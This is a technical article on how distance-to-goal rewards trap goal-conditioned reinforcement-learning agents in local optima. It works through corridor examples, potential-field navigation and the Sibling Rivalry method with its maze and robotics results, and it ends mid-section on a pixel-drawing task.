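# Local optima from distance-to-goal rewards in goal-conditioned agents

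## How a distance reward can hold an agent away from its goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Training changes the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, so that it collects more total reward. In many tasks, the agent has to reach a particular position. For example, a robot arm has to bring its gripper to a point in the air, or a simulated four-legged robot has to reach the far end of a maze. An obvious reward for such tasks is one that increases as the agent gets closer to the goal.

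The effect of a distance reward depends on how one measures distance. If the reward uses straight-line distance, which ignores walls, the agent can settle at a spot just across a wall from its goal, even when the walk around is long. Such a spot is a local optimum: every small change in behaviour lowers the reward, though a very different behaviour would raise it. Roboticists encountered this problem in the 1980s with robots that did no learning, and researchers were still publishing on it in October 2026.

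### Goals and rewards in symbols

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a distribution of starting states. The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the discounted reward it can expect to collect:

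$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that can happen when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Many experiments use episodes, which are attempts of limited length, and some of these set $\gamma=1$, so rewards are summed without discounting.

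A goal-conditioned policy, written $\pi(a\mid s,g)$, takes the goal $g$ as a second input beside the current state, so one policy can serve many goals. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, draw a start and a goal at the beginning of each episode and count a success once $d(s,g)\le\delta$, where $d$ is some distance and $\delta$ a tolerance. A sparse reward pays for success and for nothing else:

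$$r_{\text{sparse}}=1\ \text{ if }\ d(s,g)\le\delta,\ \text{ and }\ 0\ \text{ if not}$$

A distance reward replaces the zero with a charge that shrinks as the agent gets closer:

$$r_{\text{distance}}=1\ \text{ if }\ d(s,g)\le\delta,\ \text{ and }\ -d(s,g)\ \text{ if not}$$

As Trott and colleagues point out, the second formula requires no more knowledge than the first. Anyone who can test for success can already compute $d$. This convenience probably explains much of the second formula's popularity. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (2022) lists binary and distance-based rewards as the two common choices, and adds that agents learn more slowly from sparse signals. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) still describes distance-based rewards as a common approach, and designing good ones as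 a challenge.

Standard test environments offer both sparse and distance rewards. In the Farama Foundation's *Reach*, a robot arm must bring its gripper to within 5 cm of a target, and the user chooses either a sparse reward (−1 until the gripper arrives, 0 afterward) or the negative straight-line distance to the target. Nothing stands between the gripper and the target, so reducing that distance also moves the gripper along its route. The distance reward behaves very differently in a building, where walls can block the straight path to the goal.

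### Two corridors, three ways of paying

Take two parallel corridors, one along $y=0$ and the other along $y=2$, with a wall between them and a single connection at $x=10$. The agent starts at (0,0) and its goal is (0,2). It moves one unit per step in one of four directions, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The straight-line distance to the goal is 2. The shortest feasible path goes ten steps right, two up and ten left, so the route distance, the number of steps on that path, is 22. (The layout is an ordinary one. The smallest closed maze in the Farama Foundation's *Point Maze* consists of two short corridors joined at one end.)

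Suppose the agent pays its straight-line distance at every step of a 50-step episode. Standing still costs $50\times 2$, for a total of −100. Walking to the goal costs

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10}\sqrt{k^2+4}\;+\;\sqrt{101}\;+\;10\;+\;\sum_{k=0}^{9}k\;\approx\;59.8+10.0+10+45\;=\;124.8$$

and nothing for the 28 steps that remain after arrival. So the total for success is −124.8, and the best policy under this reward is to stay at the start and never set out. An agent that does so has learned its lesson perfectly.

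Whether standing still beats walking to the goal also depends on the episode length, the discount factor and any bonus at the goal, which a designer may have chosen for other reasons. Standing still gives a reward of −2 per step, so walking has the higher total once episodes last at least 63 steps. Discounting can remove that advantage. With $\gamma=0.95$, standing still forever gives a return of −40, while walking to the goal gives about −78, however long the episode. Without discounting, a bonus of 1 for each step the agent spends at the goal raises the 50-step total for walking to −95.8, slightly better than the −100 for standing still.

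The dense reward in *Point Maze* has a different formula, $e^{-d}$ at each step, which is always positive. In the two corridors, an agent that stood still for 50 steps would collect a total reward of about 6.8. An agent that walked to the goal would collect 29.8 if it could remain there, but only 1.8 if the episode ended on arrival, because the rewards would stop. Users of the environment can choose whether reaching the goal ends the episode. If it does, a longer time limit strengthens the incentive to stand still, because it increases only the idle agent's total.

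A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott and colleagues, 2019), raised the same difficulty with the paper. Trott and colleagues had claimed that their distance reward keeps the optimum of the sparse one. The reviewer imagined a goal on the other side of a wall and pointed out that an agent could prefer a small penalty throughout the episode to a very large one for part of it. This objection applies when the agent is penalized at every step. The published paper defines a single reward for the whole episode, computed from the final state, and with that reward the claim holds in a case like this one.

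An end charge of this kind gives −2 for standing still, −5.4 for walking to (5,0) and stopping, and +1 for reaching the goal. The best policy is again to go to the goal, but standing still has become a local optimum because stopping anywhere along a long stretch of the route gives a worse result. Stopping at the far end of the lower corridor gives −10.2. On the way back along the upper corridor, the reward for stopping rises by 1 per step. At (2,2), after 20 steps, it equals the reward for standing still, and at (1,2), after 21, it first exceeds it. An agent therefore has to get all but the last step of the route right before it earns more than it would have by standing still.

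Randomness in the corridors can even change which policy is best. Suppose a fault strands the agent at (10,0) on a fraction of its walks. Setting out then beats staying only if the walk succeeds more than 73% of the time, because a failed walk lowers the return by 10.2. Under a sparse reward, any chance of success would make setting out worthwhile.

The reviewer suggested a remedy: pay for increments, so that the agent earns each reduction in distance and forfeits each increase. Without discounting the payments cancel in sequence,

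$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[d(s_t,g)-d(s_{t+1},g)\big]=d(s_0,g)-d(s_T,g)$$

and only the endpoints matter. Arriving earns +2, standing still earns 0, and the best policy is the right one whatever the length of the episode, provided it leaves time for 22 steps. On the way, however, the first step to the right costs 0.24 and the tenth costs 0.98, and by the far end of the corridor the agent is 8.2 in debt.

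| Behaviour over 50 steps | Charge at every step | Charge at the end | Payment for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still at (0,0) | −100 | −2 | 0 |
| Walk to (5,0) and stop | −260.9 | −5.4 | −3.4 |
| Walk to (10,0) and stop | −467.7 | −10.2 | −8.2 |
| Walk to the goal at (0,2) | −124.8 | +1 | +2 |

Apart from the bonus for arrival, the last two columns differ by a constant 2. Rewarding progress therefore gives the same slopes as penalizing distance at the end, and the same local optimum. With discounting at $\gamma=0.95$, the plain differences in distance also add up to about −1.9 for the walk to the goal, so standing still again scores higher. Potential-based shaping fixes this discounting problem by adding a reward equal to the *discounted* change in a function of state, which leaves the best policies unchanged under stated conditions.

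### A changed optimum and an unreached one

The table shows two different faults that can leave an agent stuck behind a wall. When the agent is penalized for its distance to the goal at every step of a 50-step episode, the optimal policy changes, and the agent at (0,0) is already getting the highest return it can. When it is penalized only at the end, walking to the goal is still optimal, but the learner fails to find that policy. People often describe a stuck agent as "caught in a local optimum" without checking which policy would maximize its reward.

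An agent can get stuck away from its goal because the reward favors staying there or because it hasn't found a higher-scoring route to the goal. These cases look identical from outside, but the designer can tell them apart by steering the agent to the goal by hand and comparing the total reward with what the stuck agent collects. If the successful attempt scores lower, the designer has to change the reward, because a stronger learner would stand still more reliably. If it scores higher, better exploration may be enough.

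Why would a learner go on missing a policy that scores higher? Part of the answer is that most methods improve a policy by small changes to what it already does. A policy-gradient method, the kind that Trott and colleagues used in their maze experiments, moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ along the slope of its value:

$$\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(s_0)=\sum_{s}\frac{d^{\pi_\theta}(s)}{1-\gamma}\;\sum_{a}Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\;\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

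Here $d^{\pi_\theta}$ is the discounted share of time that the current policy spends in each state, and $Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy. Suppose the agent mostly stays near (0,0). If it takes one step to the right and then follows its current policy, it ends the episode no closer to the goal than if it had stayed, and probably a little farther away. The update therefore makes stepping right less likely. In the upper corridor, stepping left from (1,2) does bring the agent closer, so $Q^{\pi_\theta}$ strongly favors that step. But the agent is almost never there, so $d^{\pi_\theta}$ gives that state almost no weight in the update.

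The agent would have to make the missing visits through exploration. Before training, when it chooses among the four directions at random, it reaches (0,2) within 50 steps about once in 85,000 attempts. Training on the distance reward then makes it prefer the left end of the lower corridor, which lowers the odds further. Trott and colleagues call a local optimum stable when continued training draws the agent's final states towards it from every policy in some surrounding region. The start of the corridor fits that description well.

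A sparse reward removes the pull back to the start but provides no pull toward the goal. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* shows that a policy which never visits a rewarding state has a gradient of exactly zero, however bad it is. The paper also considers a chain of $H+2$ states with four actions in each state and a reward only at the far end. It proves that if the policy gives the correct action a probability below one quarter in every state, the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$ for sufficiently long chains. At $H=600$ that is less than $10^{-71}$, while the policy falls short of the best one by at least 75 units of value. A sparse reward can therefore leave the learner with a gradient too small to follow, whereas a distance reward gives it a clear gradient that points backwards at the start of the corridor.

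Fixed starting points can also help keep the agent stuck. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that when the policy is a simple table, with separate action probabilities for each state, the objective has no stationary point other than an optimal one. Its bound on how far a nearly stationary policy can fall short depends on how thinly the starting states cover the state space, and it becomes useless if some states never serve as starts. In the corridors, if some episodes begin at (1,2), the agent soon learns to step left. Starts at (2,2) and (3,2) then build on that, and the correct behaviour spreads backwards along the route until it reaches (0,0). This requires being able to place the agent anywhere, including right beside its goal. The simple-table result also does not cover neural-network policies.

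### Potential fields, and functions with one minimum

The trap predates these learning methods. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, proposed steering a robot by imaginary forces. The goal attracts the robot with a force $-k_p(x-x_d)$, proportional to the gap between its position $x$ and the target $x_d$. Each obstacle repels it with a force that grows without limit as the robot nears the obstacle's surface and is zero beyond a set distance. The robot moves down the resulting artificial potential field and needs no planned path. Khatib ran the scheme in real time on an industrial arm, with moving obstacles.

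Khatib also wrote that in a cluttered space, local minima can bring the robot to a stable rest short of its goal, because the method uses only local information about its surroundings. For a robot at (0,0) in the two corridors, the goal pulls straight up, the wall pushes straight down, and at some point the two forces cancel. Neither force has any component towards the opening at $x=10$. Khatib proposed that a higher level of control set intermediate goals and that the force field guide the robot between them.

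Five years later, Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, described their experience with a wheeled robot called CARMEL. They listed four problems that they considered inherent in potential fields. The first was that the robot could get trapped in a local minimum, such as a dead end inside a U-shaped obstacle. Rules of thumb could get it out, but probably by a poor path, so they preferred to run a global path planner whenever the robot detected a trap. They later abandoned potential fields, though traps were not the main reason. The robot also turned away from gaps between close obstacles, and at speed it oscillated along walls and in narrow passages.

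Other researchers tried to design functions without spurious local minima. Rimon and Koditschek (1990), in *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces*, define a navigation function as a map from the robot's free space to the interval from 0 to 1 that has a unique minimum, at the destination, and takes its highest value exactly on the obstacle boundaries. It must also be smooth away from sharp corners, with a bounded gradient and no degenerate critical points (points where the gradient is zero and the second derivatives don't show whether the point is a minimum, a maximum or a saddle). A robot that descends such a function avoids all obstacles and reaches its destination from almost every starting position. *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions* (1992) gives an explicit formula for a disc-shaped space with smaller discs as obstacles,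 and extends it to more complicated shapes by changes of coordinates.

A navigation function leads an agent to the goal from almost all starting positions, but not necessarily from every one. LaValle (2020), in *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek*, explains that if obstacles leave holes in the free space, any smooth function on it must have level points besides the goal. Under the definition of a navigation function, these other points are not minima, and the starting positions that lead to them make up a set of measure zero.

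The larger drawback is that Rimon and Koditschek assume a perfect description of every obstacle in advance, an assumption they call unrealistic. LaValle adds that their construction is hard to apply correctly to complicated problems in many dimensions.

In the two corridors, a function with the right shape is easy to write using route distance. If the penalty is the route distance at the end of the episode, the agent gets −22 for standing still, −17 for stopping at (5,0) and −12 for stopping at (10,0), so every step along the path improves the result. If the penalty applies at every step, standing still totals −1,100 over 50 steps and walking to the goal totals −231. The changed optimum and the local optimum both disappear. However, computing the penalty requires knowing the way to the goal from every point, and the agent learns by trial and error because it lacks that knowledge.

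Agents can instead learn to estimate step counts from their own experience, but the learned estimate may repeat the errors of straight-line distance. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers with Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*, studied agents that receive no hand-written distance reward. A network called the critic represents states and goals as points and uses the straight-line distance between those points to estimate how hard a goal is to reach. The researchers tested it in a U-shaped maze, with goals that were close in a straight line but far away by the actual route. In networks 16 layers deep, the critic's estimate tended to improve towards the wall. Critics that measured distance in a curved, hyperbolic space did not share this bias. Flat-space networks can also learn the shape of the route, though they may need far more layers.

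## Sibling Rivalry in point and ant mazes

Distance rewards can also trap methods that don't use gradients. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest obstacle and four for the direction of the goal. Each network drove the robot for a fixed time, and its score was a constant minus the robot's final straight-line distance to the goal. High-scoring networks became the parents of new ones.

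The harder of the two maps had dead ends that led towards the goal and an open route that began by leading away from it. Selection by distance solved this map in 3 of 40 runs, each with up to 250,000 evaluations. This was no better than random selection, which solved it in 4 of 40.

Lehman and Stanley then removed the goal from the score. In their method, novelty search, a network's score is the sparseness of the area where its robot ended up:

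$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's final position and the $\mu_i$ are the $k$ nearest final positions reached by the current population and by an archive of earlier, unusual networks. A dead end scores well the first time a robot reaches it and badly once many have. With all other settings unchanged, novelty search solved the hard map in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 evaluations on average. On the easier map both methods always succeeded, but selection by distance needed about three times as many evaluations.

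The result depends on the walls around the maze. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, letting robots leave the maze, novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and distance-based search in 2 of 100, not a significant difference. Robots can always find new places to go outside the maze, but going there doesn't help them learn to navigate its corridors.

Sibling Rivalry, which Trott and colleagues proposed in 2019, lies between these two ways of scoring. It still rewards closeness to the goal but adds a small reward for novelty, measured against one other attempt by the same policy.

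### From a hand-placed anti-goal to paired rollouts

Trott and colleagues introduce the idea on a warped circular track. The agent observes its position in the plane, takes five steps along the track and receives a reward that depends only on where it stops. Because the track bends, one point is close to the goal in a straight line, but an agent there must first move farther away to reach the goal. An agent trained on the plain distance reward ends up at that point and stays there.

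On a track this simple, anyone can see where the trap is, so the designer can add a bonus for avoiding it. The modified reward uses an anti-goal $\bar g$, a state from which the reward pushes the agent away:

$$r'(s,g,\bar g)=1\ \text{ if }\ d(s,g)\le\delta,\ \text{ and }\ \min\big[0,\,-d(s,g)+d(s,\bar g)\big]\ \text{ if not}$$

Here $s$ is the final state. Distance from the anti-goal offsets the penalty for distance from the goal, but the total is capped at zero, so a failure always scores lower than a success. With the anti-goal at the trap, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal.

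In a real maze, the designer usually doesn't know where the traps are, and a fixed anti-goal may create new ones. Trott and colleagues therefore estimate where the trap is from the policy's behaviour. They run the policy twice from the same start towards the same goal and call the two rollouts siblings. They then use each sibling's final state as the other's anti-goal.

Their reason for expecting this to work concerns the direction in which training moves a policy. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the probability that rollout $\tau$ ends closer to the goal than a sibling does. A policy that maximizes $2\phi(\tau)-1$, a stand-in for the distance reward, follows the gradient

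$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(\tau\mid g)\,\big(2\phi(\tau)-1\big)\big]$$

Training on the plain distance reward makes rollouts that usually beat their siblings more likely and those that usually lose less likely. The winners' final states therefore predict where this reward will take the policy. If that is a local optimum, repelling the other rollouts from it should help. Trott and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about learning and do not prove that the method escapes local optima.

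One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a start and a goal, and run the policy twice from that start to the end of the episode.
2. Score each rollout with $r'$, using the other's final state as the anti-goal.
3. Find out which of the two ended closer to the goal.
4. Keep the farther rollout. Keep the closer one only if it reached the goal, or if the two ended within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other.
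5. After several such pairs, update the policy on the rollouts that remain.

The method adds only one setting, the threshold $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0$, a closer rollout is used for training only if it succeeds, and with an infinite $\epsilon$ every rollout is used. The critic, the network that estimates expected reward, receives the anti-goal as an input, but the policy doesn't, so the trained agent can run without a sibling.

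On the warped track, with $\epsilon=0$, the closer siblings first gathered at the trap and later at the goal.

### The two corridors with siblings

In the two corridors, the goal at (0,2) is just across the wall from the start at (0,0). Suppose one sibling stays at the start and the other walks to (5,0). The one at the start is 2 from the goal and 5 from its sibling, so its reward would be $-2+5=3$, which the formula caps at 0. The other gets $-5.39+5=-0.39$, compared with −5.39 under the plain reward. If both siblings stay at (0,0), the distance between them is 0 and each gets −2.

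| Final position | Plain distance reward | Paired reward, sibling at (0,0) | Paired reward, sibling at (5,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| (5,0) | −5.39 | −0.39 | −5.39 |
| (10,0) | −10.20 | −0.20 | −5.20 |
| (5,2) | −5 | 0 | −3 |
| (0,2), the goal | +1 | +1 | +1 |

With a sibling at the start, the slope along the lower corridor has turned round: every step to the right now raises the reward. The triangle inequality explains why this is general. Let $s_f$ be the final state of the farther sibling and $s_c$ that of the closer one. The straight line from $s_f$ to the goal can't be longer than the detour through $s_c$:

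$$d(s_f,g)\le d(s_f,s_c)+d(s_c,g)$$

Rearranging gives

$$-d(s_f,g)+d(s_f,s_c)\ \ge\ -d(s_c,g)$$

The farther sibling's score is therefore never lower than the negative of the closer sibling's distance to the goal. If most rollouts end at (0,0), a rollout that ends anywhere else loses nothing, because it scores at least −2, the score that two idle siblings receive.

The same inequality also limits how much the agent can gain by leaving. If it stops short of the goal, its score can rise only from −2 to 0, however long the detour is. The first five steps to the right add 1.61 of that, and the next five add only 0.19. While the sibling is at (0,0), the reward is 0 along the whole upper corridor, so it doesn't guide the agent toward the goal there. It does once the sibling has also reached the upper corridor. With a sibling at (5,2), for example, stopping at (4,2) scores −3 and stopping at (3,2)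 scores −1.

The reward also keeps a policy from settling completely on either behaviour, because it depends on what the sibling does. Suppose the agent always either stays at (0,0) or walks to (5,0), and training uses every rollout. When a fraction $p$ of rollouts are walks, staying earns $-2(1-p)$ on average and walking earns $-0.39-5p$. The two are equal at $p\approx0.23$. Below that fraction, walking earns more, and above it, staying does. Under the plain reward, $p$ would fall to zero.

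The threshold $\epsilon$ strengthens the push outward. In the pair that ends at (0,0) and (5,0), the rollout that stayed scores higher, and learning from it would teach the agent to stay. Any $\epsilon$ below 5 excludes that rollout from the update and leaves only the one that moved away. If both siblings stay, both are included and score −2 each, so a rollout that stays enters the update mostly when its score is low.

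### Results in the two mazes

The point maze is a 10-by-10 area of corridors with exactly one path between any two squares. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has 50 steps to come within 0.15 units of a goal near the top right. It observes its own coordinates and the goal's, but it can detect walls only by bumping into them. Trott and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. The distance reward came only at the end of an episode, so going to the goal was still the best policy.

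In the U-shaped ant maze, the agent is a simulated four-legged robot that must get from one end of the U to a goal at the other. A high-level policy steers it by setting a subgoal every 20 time steps, up to 25 times per episode. A low-level policy, trained on the robot's distance to the subgoal, moves the legs. The comparison concerns the high-level policy.

Trott and colleagues also tried two ways of learning without a distance reward. Hindsight relabelling treats a state the agent reached as if it had been the goal, so the agent still learns from failed rollouts. Curiosity gives the agent a bonus for transitions that a separate network predicts badly. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent found the goal.

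| Method | Point maze | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the plain distance reward | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| PPO with Sibling Rivalry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| PPO with curiosity and a sparse reward | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Hindsight relabelling and a sparse reward | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5, never at a high success rate |

In the point maze, the agents with the plain reward always settled in a corridor at the top that was close to the goal but not directly connected to it. With siblings, the agents' final positions moved through a series of such dead ends and then reached the goal.

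Five runs are few, but enough for the main comparison. If pairing made no difference, a 5 to 0 split in its favour would occur about once in 252 such experiments. The lead over hindsight relabelling in the ant maze is much less certain, at least when measured by how many runs found the goal. The task also suited hindsight relabelling poorly. Earlier versions of the ant maze drew goals from all over the maze, so an agent could learn the near ones first and work outward. Trott and colleagues put every goal at the far end, reasoning that real tasks don't always include easy goals, and they say this makes learning considerably harder.

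Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal can also settle short of it. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) maps where such agents' trained policies end up and finds that some draw the agent to states other than the goal. Success fell as the route from start to goal grew longer, but goals at similar distances could produce very different patterns of attraction.

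Wide exploration probably accounts for a good part of Sibling Rivalry's advantage. One conference reviewer asked whether the method did anything beyond increasing the diversity of states, and another asked for a comparison with the *Grid Oracle*. Trott and colleagues added this comparison to their appendix. The Grid Oracle baseline divides the floor into cells and, at the end of the episode, gives the agent a bonus for the number of cells it visited, on top of the sparse reward. The bonus helped agents find the goal, and they needed slightly less experience than with Sibling Rivalry, but they solved both mazes less consistently. The distance term seems to add reliability, since an agent rewarded for visiting cells has no particular reason to finish at the goal until it has found it.

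### The corridor objection and the threshold

One reviewer of Trott and colleagues' paper raised a sharper objection. The reviewer asked what makes the agent go forward in a long, straight corridor, with the start at one end and the goal at the other, if training pushes the policy away from whichever rollout ended closer to the goal. If the original distance term does, the reviewer argued, the method should fail in a U-shaped maze, where that term steers the agent toward the wall. The reviewer suggested testing both mazes.

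A little algebra helps with the first half. Put the start at 0 and the goal at $L$, and let the siblings stop at $x_f<x_c$. The farther one scores

$$-(L-x_f)+(x_c-x_f)=-(L-x_c)$$

Its own position has cancelled out. It gets the same score wherever it stops, as long as it stops short of its sibling, so farther rollouts carry no forward pull at all. The closer one scores

$$-(L-x_c)+(x_c-x_f)$$

or 0 if that is positive. For this rollout the two distances add up, and each extra unit of progress is worth 2. The pull towards the goal therefore comes from the closer rollouts, which the method throws away unless they succeed or end within $\epsilon$ of their siblings. Two rollouts of the same policy often end near each other, which is presumably how enough of them survive.

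Trott and colleagues tested Sibling Rivalry in straight corridors of length 5 to 25 and in U-shaped mazes with a total length of 7 to 31. It learned the corridor task quickly, and in the longest corridor it did so at every threshold they tried, even though these thresholds excluded closer rollouts fairly aggressively. It also solved the U-shaped mazes. Curiosity and hindsight relabelling failed on the longest versions of both.

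In the hardest U-maze, the local optimum lay on average about 1.5 units from the goal, and the agent had to move roughly ten times that distance away before it could reach the goal. The authors told the reviewers that good results there required a threshold $\epsilon$ between 0.2 and 0.8. The triangle inequality may explain why the range was so narrow. An agent 1.5 units from its goal can gain at most 1.5 by leaving, and that small gain has to be enough to lead it through a detour of about 15 units. A loose threshold includes closer rollouts that pull the agent back, while a very strict one leaves almost nothing to pull it forward as it approaches the goal.

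The same trade-off appears in the point maze, where Trott and colleagues repeated the experiment with thresholds from 0 to 10 units. They describe three kinds of outcome:

- At low thresholds the agent explored too much. Siblings drifted apart, and progress towards the goal was slow.
- At intermediate thresholds the agent followed the distance signal but kept its final positions varied enough to leave each dead end, and it solved the maze.
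- At high thresholds it explored too little and settled in the top corridor, just as it did with the plain distance reward.

The last outcome shows that the repelling reward isn't enough by itself in this maze. At the highest thresholds, both siblings still received the modified reward, but the agent got stuck. Leaving out the closer rollouts also helps prevent this. In the block-building tasks, however, the method worked best with every rollout included.

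For their main results, Trott and colleagues used a threshold of 5 in the point maze and 10 in the ant maze. They expect a coarse search to be enough in practice, which seems fair for the point maze. But the range of good thresholds shrinks as straight-line distance becomes a worse guide to the route, so the search is hardest in the mazes that need the method most. A designer also can't work out the right threshold from the map without already knowing a good deal about the route.

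The corridor reviewer raised the paper's score from 5 to 6 after the reply, but admitted they did not fully understand why the method worked in the U-maze.

### Whether the best policies stay the same

Trott and colleagues claim that Sibling Rivalry preserves the optimal policies of the sparse-reward task. A reviewer disagreed, calling the reward a heuristic that doesn't guarantee this. Who is right depends on whether an agent can succeed at the task every time.

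Suppose some policy reaches the goal every time. Each of its rollouts then earns 1, whatever the sibling rollout does. No rollout can earn more than 1, and a failed one can't earn more than 0, so any policy that sometimes fails has a lower average. The claim therefore holds in this case, because the best policies under both the paired and sparse rewards are exactly those that always succeed.

The argument no longer holds if even the best policy sometimes fails, because failures don't all receive the same reward. In the earlier example of corridors where a fault strands some walkers at (10,0), suppose half of all walks succeed. The best policy under the sparse reward is to walk every time, but under the plain distance reward it is never to set out.

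Under the paired reward, with every rollout included, a stranded walker scores −0.20 if its sibling stayed at the start, 0 if its sibling reached the goal, and −10.20 if its sibling is stranded beside it. An idle rollout scores −2 beside another idle one and 0 beside any walker. If a fraction $w$ of rollouts are walks, the average scores are

$$\text{staying: } -2(1-w)\qquad\quad \text{walking: } 0.5-0.10(1-w)-2.55\,w$$

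They are equal at $w\approx0.54$. An agent choosing between these two behaviours would therefore walk in about 54% of episodes and succeed in about 27%. That is much better than never walking, but only about half the success rate of the best policy under the sparse reward. A threshold below 10 weakens the incentive to stay, because it discards the idle rollout whenever its sibling is stranded. How much this helps depends on the learning algorithm.

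The related claim, that the paired reward turns into the sparse one as the agent improves, is better supported. If one sibling succeeds, its final state lies within $\delta$ of the goal, so the distances from any other point to that state and to the goal differ by at most $\delta$. A failed rollout paired with it therefore scores between $-\delta$ and 0, and a successful rollout always scores 1. The paired reward can differ from the sparse one by more than $\delta$ only when both siblings fail, which happens in 1% of pairs for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time.

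The distortion matters most while the agent is still bad at the task, which is also when it needs help from the shaped reward. It persists only if the agent can't become good at the task. In a maze with fixed walls and enough time, a competent agent can succeed almost every time, so the distortion doesn't change the optimum. A designer would have to check whether this still holds for a task where half of all attempts fail through bad luck.

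### Requirements and later use

Sibling Rivalry needs complete rollouts before each update because their final states determine the rewards. It also needs a distance measure that can be used to determine whether a rollout succeeded, and enough control over the environment to repeat an episode with the same start and goal. It was designed for on-policy learning, in which each update uses only rollouts from the current policy.

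The reviewers worried most about this control. One pointed out that some environments generate a new map for each episode, and that a physical robot may not be able to return to exactly the same spot. Trott and colleagues tested a milder version of the problem by drawing the siblings' starts independently. Learning became faster in the point maze and stayed about the same in a grid task. However, both starts in the point maze still came from the same small corner, and the authors caution that the result might differ where different starts lead to different traps.

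Sibling Rivalry later helped in a setting where nobody had deliberately chosen a distance reward. In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained agents to acquire a set of skills, each of which should lead to a different region of a maze. Their reward was the log-probability of the agent's position under a bell curve centred on the skill's region. This reward falls with straight-line distance from the centre and ignores walls, so it created the same local optima. In a maze with narrow passages between rooms, Campos and colleagues found Sibling Rivalry crucial. In an easier maze they could train the skills without it, but far more of their runs got stuck.

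Sibling Rivalry can also be combined with other changes to the reward. *SIBRE* (Nath, Ray and colleagues, 2020) rewards an agent for beating its own recent average. At the end of an episode, the agent receives $G_t-\rho_t$, where $G_t$ is the episode's total reward and $\rho_t$ is a running average of earlier totals. When this was added to Sibling Rivalry in the point maze, the agent reached the best policy sooner than with Sibling Rivalry alone. The comparison used three runs. Since Sibling Rivalry already solved this maze, the comparison tested only speed, not whether the combination would escape local optima that Sibling Rivalry can't.

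Sibling Rivalry did less well in a robotics comparison by Ding, Tang and colleagues (2023), *Magnetic Field-Based Reward Shaping for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, in which a three-jointed arm had to reach targets while avoiding obstacles. They compared existing methods with their own reward, which treats the target and the obstacles as magnets. They measured the average length of an attempt over 10,000 episodes, with a limit of 1,000 steps, where shorter is better. In the task with a fixed target and three obstacles that changed position between episodes, the magnetic reward averaged 381 steps, Sibling Rivalry 525 and the sparse reward 983. Ding and colleagues rate Sibling Rivalry the best of the existing methods they tried, but its results varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 111 steps in that task. In the hardest task, where the target also moved between episodes,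 it averaged 963 steps and had no advantage over the next-best existing method.

Ding and colleagues did not test the method quite as designed, because they ran every method on an off-policy algorithm, which learns from a store of old rollouts. They attribute the wide variation to the paired reward's lack of a term for obstacles, which the magnetic reward has, and to the lack of a guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

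More recent work has found a similar repulsion without sibling pairs or a threshold. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies an agent that heads for states whose learned representations resemble the goal's. As the agent visits an area without finding the goal there, training makes that area's representation less similar to the goal's, and the agent moves on, so each visited dead end becomes a kind of anti-goal. If the agent never finds the goal, the similarity eventually falls to zero across the whole maze and no longer guides the agent.

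Sibling comparisons have also been used to train models that generate video. *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training* (2026) considers an event with two possible outcomes, one of which occurs 65% of the time. According to its analysis, a reward that only compares each generated video with a recorded one drives the model to produce the more common outcome every time, while adding a comparison between independently generated siblings keeps that outcome's share at about 65%.

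## Robot arms and block building: tasks where early attempts raise the distance

An agent trained with a distance reward can get stuck even when nothing blocks its way and the best route never leads away from the goal. Trott and colleagues showed this with a drawing task on a 13 by 13 grid of pixels, which are all off at the start. At each of 50 steps, the agent either moves to a neighbouring pixel or toggles the one it is on. It sees its own position, the current picture and the goal picture, and it succeeds when the two pictures match exactly. The distance to the goal is the number of pixels that differ between them.

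A competent agent never has to increase this distance. Moving leaves it unchanged, and each correct toggle lowers it by 1. But an untrained agent toggles pixels more or less at random. If the goal has 20 lit pixels, a random toggle on the blank grid hits one of them with probability 20/169, or about 12%, and otherwise adds an error. The expected change in distance is

$$\frac{149}{169}-\frac{20}{169}=\frac{129}{169}\approx 0.76$$

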